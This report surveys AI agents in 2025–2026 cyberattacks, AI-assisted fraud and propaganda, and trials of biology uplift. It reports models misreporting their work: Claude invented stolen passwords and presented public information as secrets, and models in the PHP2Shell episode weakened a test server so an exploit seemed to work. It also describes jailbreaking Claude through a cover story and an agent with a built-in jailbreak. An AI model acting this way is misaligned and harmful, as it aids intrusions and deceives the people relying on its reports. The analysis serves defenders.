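AI agents have broken into government bodies, a university and an internet provider, mostly through ordinary weaknesses. Many of their attempts have failed. In the espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, people approved the important steps. A year later, Google described an intrusion that it believes AI carried out with no human involvement at any stage. In most of the 2026 cases, investigators know what the attackers got into but not which models they used or how much of the work people did.

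### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic calls the group behind the 2025 campaign GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsored it. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. They included large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss. The operators got past Claude's training to refuse by posing as a cybersecurity firm testing its clients' defences.

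Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that human operators chose the targets, while Claude mapped the networks, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted through what it found. At one technology company, Claude searched the databases and graded the material by its intelligence value. The operators stepped in at an estimated four to six points in an operation, mainly to approve the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of data to take.

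If Claude did 80–90% of the work, as Anthropic estimated, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. But the estimate doesn't reflect how much each task matters. A person might need only two minutes to decide whether to use a stolen password, but a bad decision could expose the whole operation.

Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins among the 30 or so targets. Guru and colleagues later wrote that the group's victims included government and critical infrastructure organisations in several countries.

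Claude also made things up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which used up some of the time it saved them. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. False passwords are a particular problem. The group attacking Marrowby Freight, for example, could test a password only on Marrowby's own systems, where every failed login leaves a record.

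Anthropic could see what the operators asked for and what Claude did, so it is a good source on Claude's share of the work and on its mistakes. Outsiders have had little to check. One critical article, *Anthropic's AI attack story*, points out that the company published no internet addresses, file fingerprints or logs, which security firms usually publish so that others can look for the same attackers. The complaint is fair, especially since Anthropic sells the product whose abilities it was describing, but it doesn't show that the campaign was invented. Anthropic also reported that the spies fooled Claude and that Claude then gave them misleading results, which a company that only wanted to advertise Claude would be unlikely to report.

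### CyberStrikeAI

GTG-1002 had to build its own agent framework, but by late 2026 attackers could download one. CyberStrikeAI is an open-source framework for penetration testing, in which security specialists attack a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. It plans an attack, divides the work among agents and keeps control of the computers they get into. These functions are equally useful to attackers who don't have permission.

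In October 2026, somebody used CyberStrikeAI against organisations in Japan. TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security division, found the evidence on one of three exposed servers that attackers had been using, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). CyberStrikeAI had split the work among 44 agents and produced a report on each of at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan. The reports all had the same format and included an index of evidence. TrendAI says the organisations underwent "validation activity", which means checking whether a weakness is real, so 19 isn't a count of break-ins.

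People led the operations behind the other two servers. In one, the attackers used a language model to help with planning and tool building over 24 days in August and September. They got into a mapping server that still had its default password, and took land and business records, Windows passwords and email. In the other, an experienced attacker used AI only to develop tools and scripts. TrendAI concluded that AI had given the attackers more workers, but that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". It could not tell which models any of them used.

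CyberStrikeAI had also featured in an earlier campaign against FortiGate firewalls, which control the traffic between a company's network and the internet. Amazon documented a campaign against the same product in early 2026. TechBriefly's *AI lowering barriers for large scale cyberattacks, Microsoft says* (2026) reports that a Russian-speaking hacker with limited skills used AI services to breach more than 600 of the firewalls in 55 countries over five weeks, or about 17 a day.

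The most detailed account of a CyberStrikeAI intrusion is Microsoft's *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026), which describes an attack on an unnamed internet provider. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026), the attackers began with a web application the provider had written in-house. About seven minutes after the first command that investigators recovered, they were looking up subscribers' names, addresses and telephone numbers. Within 13 minutes they had planted web shells, small programs that let an attacker control a server through its website, on three more servers. At Marrowby, which has only two IT staff, an attack this fast could go unnoticed while both were at lunch.

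A lot went wrong for the attackers. Logins to the databases failed, one of their tools misread the data it collected, and the network blocked the servers from connecting directly to the attackers' computers. Each time, they changed something and tried again. When the connections were blocked, they took only minutes to find another server inside the company that could reach the internet and to send their traffic through it. They collected data, spread to other servers and set up this route at the same time, whereas a lone human attacker would probably have done these one after another.

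Microsoft is more cautious about AI's part in the attack than about the attack itself. The compromised servers had been in contact with an address that hosted a CyberStrikeAI control page, which shows that the attacker had the tool, but Microsoft says it doesn't show how the operator and the AI divided the work. According to ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026), Microsoft thinks AI sped up the cycle of failure and correction but that the evidence doesn't establish full autonomy. A skilled person with good scripts might have matched some of the speed. The times also leave out how long the attackers spent finding the provider and a way in.

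Microsoft found task labels and commands written in a similar style in seven other intrusions. The victims included a government organisation, a national rail operator, a retailer and a university. Microsoft could not connect the intrusions to one attacker or confirm that CyberStrikeAI was involved.

ThreatBook, which acquired CyberStrikeAI in September 2026, discontinued the open-source version in late November because attackers were abusing it. This probably won't achieve much, because people can keep using the copies they have, and the attacker who targeted the internet provider had already replaced CyberStrikeAI with a modified version of ARTEX, another open-source framework.

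### How widely attackers use agent frameworks

*ARTEX and Friends*, published by Google's threat analysts and Mandiant on 30 October 2026, describes attackers using such frameworks for "highly-automated intrusions". The month before, Google had seen only the more adventurous attackers starting to move from simple prompts to agents. The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* quotes Google as calling the adoption of these frameworks a "paradigm shift towards intrusions occurring at machine speed".

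In August, the security company Dream described a similar attack, apparently against government systems in Taiwan, in which the attackers ran up to eight open-source agents at once. The agents changed tactics when one approach failed, according to Netzwoche's *Hacker greifen Regierung mit Team von KI-Agenten an* (2026). Otto reports that Google said in November it had also seen open-source frameworks used against an American aerospace organisation and several organisations in Asia.

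Italy's national incident response team described agents that broke into many systems within a few hours, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). The team's bulletin also mentions an open-source agent with a built-in jailbreak, so its users don't have to know how to get past a model's safeguards.

The frameworks leave recognisable traces. Microsoft noticed the labelled tasks and the rapid cycle of trying, failing and fixing. The Italian team observed, however, that each action by itself looks like normal traffic. One request for a customer's record looks ordinary, but a thousand in a few minutes from an unfamiliar address stand out, so defenders have to look at the number and order of requests as well as their content.

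### The operation against French websites

Google reported on 16 November 2026 what it believes was the first fully automated attack, but didn't name a group or a state. According to Otto, Google inferred from comments in the attackers' code that they spoke Russian. Stolen data on their server suggested that they had targeted French media, entertainment and education websites. Le Fil IA's *Google a découvert des agents IA pirates* (2026), a summary that AI agents wrote from a French news article, says Google began investigating because the attackers had left the server open to the internet.

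The attackers' system, which Google calls exploit_agent, takes advantage of the patch gap. It watches for fixes to widely used software, compares the code before and after each fix to find the flaw, then writes and runs an exploit. The French operation used its exploits on real websites, whereas Epoch AI's Firefox experiment ran only on the researchers' own computers.

Exploit_agent combines several models, including some of the most advanced available and others that run on computers the attackers control. If a hosted model refused a request or its provider closed the account, the attackers might have been able to give the task to another. Anthropic was in a stronger position against GTG-1002 because that group depended on Claude.

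The stolen data show that the attackers succeeded against at least some victims, but it is unknown how many websites they tried or how many they got into. Other attackers seem to have had trouble with the same kind of work. On 21 October, developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Google found that most did not work and thinks AI probably wrote them. A system that runs its exploits automatically can at least detect quickly which ones fail.

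A server containing both the attack software and the victims' data is strong evidence that these attackers had built an automatic system and stolen something. It is harder to tell from the server whether anyone intervened in a particular theft. The investigators also found scripts for guessing passwords and planting web shells, including one that deleted rival attackers' web shells, and a person could have run these by hand. Google nevertheless says that the attackers had automated both the discovery and the exploitation of vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop". *Google découvre une véritable usine à pirater pilotée par l'IA* (Lazzaroni, 2026) describes the same system as working with limited human intervention.

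### The Swiss cases

The following week, Switzerland confirmed its first attacks by AI agents. *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, an advisory that the Swiss National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published on 24 November, said that the agents had got into the victims' systems in every case the centre knew of. Two days later the centre's director, Florian Schütz, told the public broadcaster SRF that four of five attacks had succeeded. Three of the five were against operators of critical infrastructure, which includes electricity, water and telecoms, and two of those three succeeded. There were no major outages. Constantin (2026), in *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, notes that nobody explained why the count had changed.

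The count changed again on 2 December, when Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026) reported attacks on ten institutions, three of them successful. The attackers got into one of the six cantonal authorities they tried, an IT service provider and an educational institution, but failed at two financial companies. The number of successes may have fallen from four to three because the new figures left out small and medium-sized companies that had reported attacks voluntarily. Inside IT's *KI-Agenten attackieren kritische Schweizer Infrastruktur* (2026) gives a total of 12, which it says covers critical infrastructure. It also describes one further success as a legitimate test, in which an organisation in the postal sector paid security researchers for what they found.

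Within eight days, the apparent success rate fell from 100% to 80% to 30%. Organisations notice a theft sooner than a failed attempt, so the agency probably heard about the successful attacks first. After the warning, more organisations would have known what to look for. The drop probably came from these changes in reporting rather than from the agents getting worse. The true share of attempts that succeed is probably below 30%, since agents can try many systems whose owners never notice.

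One victim, the university in Lugano, identified itself. Attackers took data on about 8,000 of its users in mid-November. Its operational director, Alan Valnegri, said that an automated agent had apparently searched the network and exploited a flaw in software for creating forms. According to the university's logs, the attacker opened all the files at the same time. This is better evidence of automation than of AI, because an ordinary script can do the same.

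The Swiss agency has not said who carried out the attacks or which models they used. The Hacker News points out that the agency's advisory mentions ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI only as examples of tools that anyone can access online. The agency says such agents generally exploit known flaws and weak or default passwords. Schütz stressed that an agent can't get into a system that has no flaw.

### What "fully automated" means

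Google's statement that no person was in the loop refers to the intrusion itself. Exploit_agent could go from a newly published fix to an attack without a person approving any step. People had still built the system, decided what it was for and given it somewhere to run. Its settings file had instructions for the user on where to enter the keys for accessing AI models. Presumably a person also had plans for the stolen data.

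TeamPCP's six-hour theft of login details also depended on a person, who contributed little but decided to commit the crime. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the attacker started with a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of written instructions for the agents.

Automatic attacks are also older than AI agents. Worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, have broken into systems without a person directing them since the 1980s. A traditional worm repeats whatever its author programmed, and it stops spreading once everyone has fixed the flaws it uses. Exploit_agent can write a new exploit when a new fix comes out, which is a better reason to call it new than the fact that it runs without a person.

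Removing human approval mainly lets attackers run more attacks. GTG-1002's operators made four to six important decisions in an operation. If each target needed that many, 30 targets would require 120 to 180 decisions, which a small team could manage, but 3,000 targets would require 12,000 to 18,000, which would overwhelm it. A system that needs no approval can work through the night and attack many websites at once, but its operators lose the chance to stop a bad step before it happens.

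A "fully automated" attack can therefore be less autonomous in some ways than one without that label. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July chose a target nobody had given them, whereas exploit_agent did what its makers designed it to do. The term also doesn't indicate skill, since an unattended system that exploits old flaws in neglected websites may be much cruder than a campaign in which people approve every important move.

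### What changed between 2025 and late 2026

The table compares the five main cases. "Unknown" means that investigators have not published the information, though they may have it.

| Case | Model | What people did | What succeeded | What failed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Claude | Chose targets, approved key steps | A handful of break-ins among about 30 targets | Most targets; some passwords and findings were false | Detailed about Claude, but outsiders can't check it |
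| CyberStrikeAI in Japan, October 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses | Unknown | Attackers' own files |
| Internet provider, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Access to subscriber records; three more servers in 13 minutes | Some logins and direct connections, until the attackers found alternatives | Strong for the intrusion, weaker for AI's share |
| French websites, 2026 | Several, partly on attackers' own machines | Built and configured the system | Data theft from an unknown number of sites | Unknown | Attackers' server; Google's conclusion that no person intervened |
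| Switzerland, November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Four of the first five attacks | One of the first five; later, most attacks on cantonal authorities | Official figures with few details |

Most of the shift from AI helping attackers to agents carrying out attacks seems to have come in the second half of 2026. In March, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) said that attackers mainly used AI to help with particular tasks. The company had seen some experiments with agents but no large-scale use, partly because agents were not reliable enough, according to VPNCentral's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage*. By the end of November, the Swiss, Italian and British authorities were all warning about attacks that agents had carried out.

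Attackers no longer need to be able to build a framework, as GTG-1002 did, because free ones exist. They also have less reason to rely on a single provider. The agents, or the people and agents together, seem to have become better at recovering from failure, as in the attack on the internet provider. These improvements came at about the same time as GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. But the models behind most of the attacks are unknown, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from stronger models, better frameworks or more practice.

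The agents still mostly get in through weaknesses that defenders already know how to fix. The Hacker News reports that the weaknesses Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw included missing or default logins, badly configured systems and passwords left in code. Some of the incidents it saw caused downtime, and others gave attackers a foothold for more agent activity. In the five main cases, investigators did not report that any agent had needed a zero-day.

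False results also remain a problem, although attackers have found ways to manage them. Claude's invented passwords in 2025 and the model-written PHP exploits in 2026 both looked right but didn't work. CyberStrikeAI's reports included evidence for each weakness, and exploit_agent tested its exploits immediately. Such checks help less with GTG-1002's other problem, Claude mistaking public information for secrets, because someone still has to judge which information is worth stealing.

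## How much do AI models help with fraud, propaganda and biological or chemical weapons?

AI models let criminals write convincing, personal messages cheaply, and people who complained to the FBI about AI-related fraud in 2025 reported losing $893 million. Propagandists can use models to publish far more than before, though much of that material seems to reach few readers. An ordinary model often suffices for fraud and propaganda, so an unrestricted one adds little. The evidence on biological weapons is mixed. Beginners answer difficult biology questions much better with a model, but in the largest laboratory trial so far, those with a model were no more likely to complete the work than those without one.

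### How well AI-written phishing works

*Engineered Persuasion* (September 2026), the newest study of AI-written phishing, tested spear phishing messages, which are fraudulent messages tailored to the recipient, at four levels of personalisation. Participants gave 1,436 usable ratings and chose to open the link in 36.9% of them. On a 100-point scale of how convincing the messages were, the most personalised scored 7.6 points higher than the least personalised. Each extra level raised the odds of opening the link by about 28%, so the odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest.

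These people knew they were in a study and only said what they would do. AI wrote every message, so the results suggest that personal details help, but they don't show that a model writes better than a criminal.

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (May 2026), one group of participants judged real phishing emails from criminals, and another judged emails that AI had written using public social media data. The published statistics imply at least 67 participants, and the two groups had similar knowledge of phishing. The AI-written emails scored higher for realism (4.17 against 3.77) and aroused little suspicion. The more personal an email seemed, the less suspicious people found it.

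The most useful figures on actual clicks are older. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a 2024 trial by Heiding and colleagues, in which software automatically researched the targets and wrote emails to them. The click rate was 54%, about the same as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for traditional phishing. Automatic tailoring predates ChatGPT. In 2018, Seymour and Tully reported click rates of 30% to 66% for a tool that wrote messages based on people's social media posts.

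The 12% makes AI look better than it is, because click rates depend so much on the story the email tells. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing experiments, includes one in which 7,225 students received imitation phishing emails. On average 13.3% clicked, but 37.3% did when the email threatened their course registration. Models seem to match skilled people at tailoring emails in this way, and they can do it for thousands of recipients without thousands of hours of work.

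How much that helps depends on the crime. If the group attacking Marrowby Freight sent a crude email to all 300 employees and 12% clicked, it would have 36 clicks. One might be enough to get into the network, so a better email would hardly change the outcome. But if the group needs a click from the one person who can approve a large payment, raising the chance from 12% to 54% matters a great deal.

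### What AI-related fraud costs

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints labeled as AI-related, or 2.2% of the roughly one million that the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received in 2025. These complaints accounted for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. According to PPC Land, this was the first edition to report AI-related losses separately.

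The table compares AI-related losses with total losses in the same category. The AI figure for investment fraud comes from iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and the AI figures for business email fraud and romance scams come from an April 2026 article by the security news site SecureWorld.

| Type of fraud | AI-related losses | All losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
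| Investment | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7% |
| Business email | $30 million | $3.0 billion | 1% |
| Romance and confidence | $19 million | $929 million | 2% |
| All types | $893 million | $20.9 billion | 4% |

In business email fraud, criminals pose as a manager or supplier and ask for a payment. Models should be very good at writing such emails, yet only 1% of the losses were labelled as involving AI. The most likely reason is that victims can't tell when a model wrote the email. They may later realise that a voice was cloned or a video altered, but a well-written email looks like any other. The FBI acknowledges that its AI figures may be too low.

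They may also be too high, because a complaint can mention AI when a swindler advertised an AI trading program that never existed. The loss would then count as AI-related even if no model helped with the fraud. Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses, so such cases could noticeably raise the total. Its large share also helps explain why the average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints.

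Voice cloning has caused alarm mainly because of calls that imitate a relative in distress. PPC Land puts reported losses from these calls at just over $5 million, less than 1% of the AI-related total. Many families probably never report such calls, but the sum is still small compared with losses from investment fraud. AI-related fraud also doesn't seem to affect older people disproportionately. They bore $352 million of the AI-related losses, according to AARP, an American organisation for older adults. That is 39%, close to the share of losses from all internet crime that people over 60 bore, which was about 37%.

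Companies face a more elaborate version, in which criminals imitate an executive's voice or face. *AI Hacking Incidents* grades the use of AI as confirmed in a 2024 video-call fraud against the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong. It labels the cases at LastPass, WPP, Ferrari and Wiz that year as attempts. Companies may be more willing to disclose a fraud they stopped than one that succeeded, so these cases are weak evidence of the usual success rate.

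### False job applicants

North Koreans have used AI to get hired by foreign companies under false names. *AI Hacking Incidents* grades two such cases from 2024 as confirmed, one involving KnowBe4, a company that trains staff to recognise phishing, and the other the login company Okta. In both cases, AI assisted a person who did the rest of the work. A model can polish a CV, prepare someone for an interview or improve their written English once they have the job, and honest applicants ask for the same help.

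An impostor who gets hired receives a salary and a genuine login. If Marrowby hired one as its third IT employee, the impostor would have access to its network without breaking in. PPC Land reports that AI-related job fraud cost almost $13 million in 2025 and that access to company networks was one of its aims. That figure is a poor guide to how many impostors have jobs, because an employer that never finds out can't report a loss, and one that does may not count the wages it paid for work that got done.

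### CERT-In's warning about payments

In November 2026 India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, warned that AI-assisted attackers had combined hacking with fraud to cause unauthorised payments at banks, other financial companies and technology firms that handle government-linked payments or payouts to suppliers. According to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026), the attackers changed business records or approval arrangements instead of attacking the payment software. The normal process then sent the money without setting off an alarm.

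CERT-In did not say how much the victims lost or who was responsible. The Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre described unauthorised transactions worth tens of millions of rupees. In one campaign against Indian companies, AI agents cut the time between first access and the final theft from days to a few hours.

Speed matters because the fraud works only until somebody compares the records with what the company really owes. CERT-In found that the victims had weak independent checks on changes to records. The agency's account doesn't establish whether a model or a person worked out which records to change. Choosing them takes knowledge of how a particular company approves payments, which is harder to get from a model than help with a known software flaw.

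### When every request looks harmless

The Indian thefts needed the kind of hacking skills that safeguards are meant to block. Most of the work behind a phishing email would not look suspicious to any provider, because it consists of ordinary office tasks such as summarising a company's public announcements and writing a polite note about a late delivery.

Software for fraud can look just as ordinary. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) mentions a network of fake dating apps that criminals designed to defraud users. Much of their code would presumably be the same as a real dating app's.

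An unrestricted model therefore improves a fraudulent email very little. It mainly saves the criminal from having to disguise the purpose of the request or risk losing an account halfway through a campaign, which can help someone sending millions of messages. For a criminal who wants one good email to Marrowby's accounts department, the public version of a leading model is probably better than an older model without refusals.

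Refusals work when the request itself reveals the purpose. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes how ChatGPT refused to help a user with links to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. But the same user also asked it to edit status reports on covert influence operations, a task that resembles routine paperwork. Anthropic saw a similar case in an operation aimed at Malaysian voters, where Claude objected to a document it had recognised as political defamation, but the operator negotiated milder wording and carried on.

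### The Russian and Iranian influence operations

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned the ChatGPT accounts behind two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian. Its report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, calls them Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines. Both hid behind people or organisations that seemed independent.

The Russian influence operation Dark Clark tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. Its operators ran a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, through an invented person called Mia Clark. They hired real researchers in Latin America, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Most of what the centre published seems to have been the researchers' own work, according to Antoniuk's (2026) *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian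 influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. They also used it for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. A few of the false claims spread widely enough that fact-checkers and officials had to deny them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that this was the first operation OpenAI rated Category 5 on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an operation spreads beyond the accounts that started it.

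The operators told their superiors that news outlets had picked up their stories, but they had reason to exaggerate. The official denials are better evidence, although they show only that the claims got noticed. According to *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026), the operators' reports also gave investigators information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

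Bogus Bylines offered online publications articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran under the names of seven invented journalists. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers, though that doesn't show how many people read the articles. Bogus Bylines used ChatGPT to improve drafts, write pitches to editors and produce batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies.

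One hard-working writer could produce a hundred articles in about 15 months, or between six and seven a month, without AI. The operation succeeded by getting editors to accept a false name. OpenAI said the two operations ["closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age"](S11) and used AI to make parts of the work easier.

### Volume and audience

Other operations used AI for much more of their content. Anthropic banned a customer who had used Claude for a network of about 70 fake news sites with invented journalists. On 11 September 2025, the sites published nearly identical articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The table shows what is known about the output and audience of five operations, with details from Antoniuk, Bot Mutiny and Anthropic.

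| Operation | Material or work that used AI | Known reach |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark (Russia) | Mostly internal reports; some fake documents and audio scripts | Fact-checks and official denials; Category 5 |
| Bogus Bylines (Iran) | Improvements to articles; batches of comments | About a dozen outlets; little reaction to comments |
| Russian state media staff | Articles, captions and scripts | One Telegram post with about 2,000 views; some text reached the air |
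| Malaysian election platform | About 1,000 false accounts, a news site and false dossiers | No sign that it reached real communities; Category 2 |
| Pro-Awami League network (Bangladesh) | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Videos on several channels, no sign of a wider audience; Category 3 |

The highest-rated operation used AI mostly for paperwork, while the Malaysian and Bangladeshi ones produced far more with AI but show little evidence of an audience. Five operations are too few to establish a rule, and AI companies chose which ones to describe. Still, the pattern fits the view of Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, who told Michigan Public (2024) that AI increases output and improves translation but doesn't solve the problem of distribution. Russian state media already have audiences, so their staff can benefit from faster writing in a way that a new, unknown website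 can't.

Audience figures can be false. The software for the Malaysian operation had a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for a million views on the prime minister's account. The operators' own records showed engagement in the millions, which Anthropic could not verify.

Even a view by a real person doesn't show that the material changed their mind. To measure that, researchers would need to compare people who saw the material with similar people who did not, and the reports on these operations contain no such comparison. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign propaganda but says it is still uncertain whether the campaigns influence public opinion. In OpenAI's other recent Russian case, the operators built a website with copied academic work and a "sovereignty"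 index favorable to Russia, but OpenAI says the campaign seems to have reached relatively small audiences.

### A laboratory trial with beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest biological uplift trial run in a real laboratory so far. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that stood in for parts of the work of making a virus.

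The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to have only the internet. Neither group received training in the tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial gives some evidence of how much a model with fewer safeguards helps a beginner.

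The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four participants with access to AI models did (5.2%), compared with five without access (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

Models may have helped with parts of the work. In a task that involved keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference could be due to chance, though it was clearer among people who attended nearly all the sessions. The model group also finished this task about six days sooner on average. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked over the later four tasks, a larger share of the model group than of the internet group reached the step.

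When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks, they estimated that using a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that models make success less likely. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The researchers designed the trial assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would succeed. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The main result is good evidence against a model turning most beginners into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks, but it can't rule out a smaller effect that would matter if many people tried.

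The participants' habits suggest some of what held them back. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because videos show how to do the physical steps. Two-fifths of the model group never uploaded a picture to a model. People who used models more did not do better at growing cells. Models also often gave wrong answers on a task that required detailed genetic analysis, and beginners were unlikely to notice.

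### Tests at a desk

Models helped much more in a study where all the work took place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a little less than three and a half times as high. The headline figure of "4.16 times" is an odds ratio.

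On a test of practical virology questions, beginners using AI models averaged 27.7%, beginners without them 5.1%, and experts without them 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to them. On many of the tests, models alone did better than beginners using them, so the beginners evidently failed to get the models' best answers or to recognise a correct one.

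In one exercise, the models gave no measurable advantage. The group with models scored 53%, and the group without them scored 58%. The researchers had given every participant the main scientific paper on the problem. Zhang and colleagues think this removed the need to find the information, which is where a model would have helped. The exercise supports that explanation but doesn't prove it, because some models also refused to answer and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

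Safeguards seem to have been a minor obstacle. In their written responses, 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. This is weaker evidence than a count of refusals would be, because participants may have met refusals and not mentioned them. The models were also from 2025, and providers have since added stronger filters.

Developers also run their own trials before releasing a model, which lets them act on the results. Zhang and colleagues report that beginners in Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 did notably better on questions about acquiring biological weapons. Those results contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. But earlier trials of this kind sometimes had only eight to ten participants and usually tested one model at a time, so their results justify caution but are a weak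 measure of the danger.

### What newer models may change

Both studies used models that are now well over a year old. The laboratory participants got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the end of the trial, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last few days. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and Hong and colleagues mention specialised biology systems that are better at the kind of analysis the trial's models often got wrong. People have also had more practice with AI. The researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

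Better answers would not remove the other barriers. The trial gave everyone a fully equipped laboratory, materials and staff to test the samples, and most people still failed. The volunteers also did each task separately, under simplified conditions. An attacker would need the same hands-on skill and would have to obtain materials, combine the tasks into one project, test the result and keep the work secret. But the volunteers had only eight weeks and could not ask anyone for help, while a determined group might have years and a trained member.

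Trained people may be a greater concern than beginners, because they can tell a good answer from a bad one and already have some of the practical skills. A model could save them time without having to teach them everything, a benefit that a trial with beginners can't measure.

Far fewer public tests of this kind have covered chemical weapons. The same general barriers apply, but the work is different, so the percentages from biology may not hold here.

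*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026 by Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how mistakes by AI developers, model distributors and governments might contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack carried out with AI's help. It notes that AI developers and government institutes now treat such an attack as a credible concern. Casper and colleagues make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first one may happen. The paper doesn't measure how much a model helps or test anyone on the steps of an attack. It is useful for directing attention to decisions that people could still change, such as how to release a model.

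### Where information was the bottleneck

Models helped most when people lacked information or the time to use it. Beginners working at their desks needed facts and explanations, and their scores rose sharply. Phishers need a plausible story for each recipient, which a model can write in seconds. In the laboratory, the clearest gain came in a task for which participants could get usable step-by-step instructions. More text did not solve a propagandist's lack of an audience or a beginner's lack of practical skill.

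Removing safeguards matters more in biology than in phishing because a request for help with a dangerous experiment is harder to pass off as office work, so a refusal can withhold something the person lacks and can't easily get elsewhere. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models is more worrying than the fact that it will write a business email. How much more worrying depends on whether the person asking can do the practical work, and the laboratory trial suggests that most beginners with mid-2025 models could not.

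## What still holds back an attacker who has a capable unrestricted model?

An attacker with a capable unrestricted model still has to check the model's work, gain useful access to a target, stay unnoticed, and turn the break-in into money without getting caught. Skill and computing cost are becoming smaller obstacles. In a large trial, people using 2025 chatbots hardly ever finished the difficult hacking exercises, but by April 2026 an agent could solve every one in under an hour. The detectable activity an attack generates has changed much less. There is little published evidence on whether AI makes it easier to collect the money or avoid arrest.

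### Exploits that only appear to work

Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*, found experts unimpressed by the exploits circulating for two PHP flaws that developers fixed in October 2026 and the press called PHP2Shell. Spencer McIntyre of the security company VulnCheck called many of the exploits "garbage and nonfunctional". The flaws had looked like an ideal opportunity for anyone with a model to use the patch gap. A day after the fix, Greig reported, more than 41 million PHP services on the internet still ran affected versions, and only about a million had the fix.

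Most of the exploits worked only on researchers' own test servers or on servers with unusual settings. Ordinary servers place parts of a program at unpredictable locations in memory, and the exploits couldn't get past this protection. McIntyre's team found a way around it, but described the work as "far from trivial".

Many users believed models that told them their exploits worked. *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability* (Taylor, 2026) describes published exploits for which the model had added a serious weakness to the test server, broken into the weakened server, and produced a convincing record of its success.

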